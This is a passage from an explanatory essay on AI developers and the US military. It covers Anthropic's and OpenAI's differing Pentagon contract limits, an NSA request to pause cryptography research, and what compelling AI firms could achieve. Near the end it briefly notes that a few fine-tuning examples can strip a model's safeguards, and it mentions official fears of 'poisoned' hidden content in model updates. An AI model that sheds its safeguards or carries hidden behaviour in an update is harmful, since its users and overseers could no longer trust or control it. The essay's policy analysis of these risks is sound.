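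Anthropic wanted to prohibit two kinds of use even if they were lawful, while OpenAI's limits mostly repeated prohibitions that it believed were already in the law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI said that its contract referred to those rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. But the Pentagon's own lawyers and officers normally decide what counts as the "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" called for in its policy on autonomous weapons. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

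The agreement gave OpenAI some practical control that Anthropic lacked. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep running its own safety filters, and involve employees with security clearances. Running the filters would let OpenAI block a request, whereas Anthropic could not see requests at all. The Pentagon called Anthropic's written ban a veto, but accepted a technical safeguard from OpenAI that could work more like one. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared most that the contract acknowledged the military's authority over lawful uses.

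Other companies had also relaxed their rules. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and that November Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies. In February 2026 the press reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work.

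Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their companies and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Former service secretaries and former defense secretary Leon Panetta also filed in support. Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit backed Anthropic, and one backed the government.

Competition weakened Anthropic's position, but it also made the government's reaction harder to justify. A military that can sign with a competitor the same evening has little need to compel a reluctant supplier and less reason to fear that supplier's limits.

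### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them.

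In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Armies wanted railways to lay second tracks or run extra trains, while the NSA wanted these companies to learn less for a while or to learn under supervision. A priority order or a takeover of a data center would not achieve this, because the agency was concerned about the knowledge itself, not the machines that produced it.

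Cryptography offers an older precedent. In the late 1970s the NSA tried to restrict academic work on codes, but by the early 1980s it had settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it papers before publication. The government has few powers to demand more. It can classify information that it owns or controls, which usually excludes privately funded mathematics, and impose secrecy on some patent applications. A company that wants government contracts may still find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA.

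The case for a pause is that banks, hospitals and governments need time to replace a broken code before criminals learn to exploit it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because discoveries can't be assumed to stay inside one country or a few companies. The NSA has mixed interests, since a weakness that endangers Americans may help it read foreign messages. Independent researchers could not check whether the agency was using a pause to repair a code or to exploit it.

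In February the government demanded that a developer remove limits on what its model could be used for. In December AI companies were adding limits to keep their models from inventing new ways to break codes, partly for security reasons. Officials can consistently want the first limits removed and the second kept, but not if they also maintain that any limit chosen by a supplier is a threat.

### What compulsion could obtain

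A future president might try to use the Defense Production Act, or a new law, to force an AI developer to serve the military. Lawyers disagree about whether the act's rated orders could override a company's terms or require a new product. Even if the courts allowed all of this, the results would depend a good deal on what the government asked for.

The government could most easily get the models that already exist. The Pentagon had a version of Claude running on systems that Anthropic could neither see nor switch off, so that copy would have kept working even if the company objected. An order would mainly have given the government a legal right to keep using it. But a government with only that copy would have needed a new order and new testing for each later model. Anthropic announced one such model, Mythos, on 7 April, five weeks after the designation, and agencies were soon seeking access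 to it.

Changing the terms would also be simple, because Anthropic's two bans were clauses in a contract and removing them would have required no engineering. Officers would have been allowed to use Claude in ways the contract had banned, but Claude would not have become any better at those uses. If Amodei was right that the model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, it would have remained so under the new contract, and officers who ignored his warning would have been responsible for the results.

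Removing a model's refusals is the easy part of retraining it for military use. Researchers showed in 2023 that ten training examples, costing less than a dollar, could strip most of the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models. An agency with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) could probably do something similar with its own staff. Making a model choose targets reliably is harder, because it takes specialized data, long testing, and engineers who understand how the model was built.

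The government's fear of "poisoned" updates is also a reason not to compel them. If officials cannot tell whether a willing supplier has hidden something in a new version, they should trust a version made under protest even less. To rely on compelled updates, they would have to be able to test models thoroughly, and if they could do that, they would have had much less reason to call Anthropic a supply chain risk.

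The government would find the work of unwilling staff hardest to obtain. A rated order binds a company, but its engineers can resign. The 1862 law put railroad employees under military discipline, but no current law does the same to AI engineers. Drafting them would require Congress, and a drafted researcher could follow every instruction and still contribute few ideas. The British government could see that an Irish train had not moved, but a manager may be unable to tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because nobody tried hard.

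Many engineers want to do defense work, and some who object to one use will accept others, as Anthropic did with offensive cyber operations. When Wilson took over the railroads in 1917, the companies' managers kept running them because they also wanted to win the war. If a country were attacked, its government might get similar cooperation from AI researchers without compelling them.

Compulsion would matter most if one developer were so far ahead that the army could not buy a comparable model elsewhere. That developer's lead would depend more on its next model than on its current one, and therefore on its researchers, who would be free to leave.
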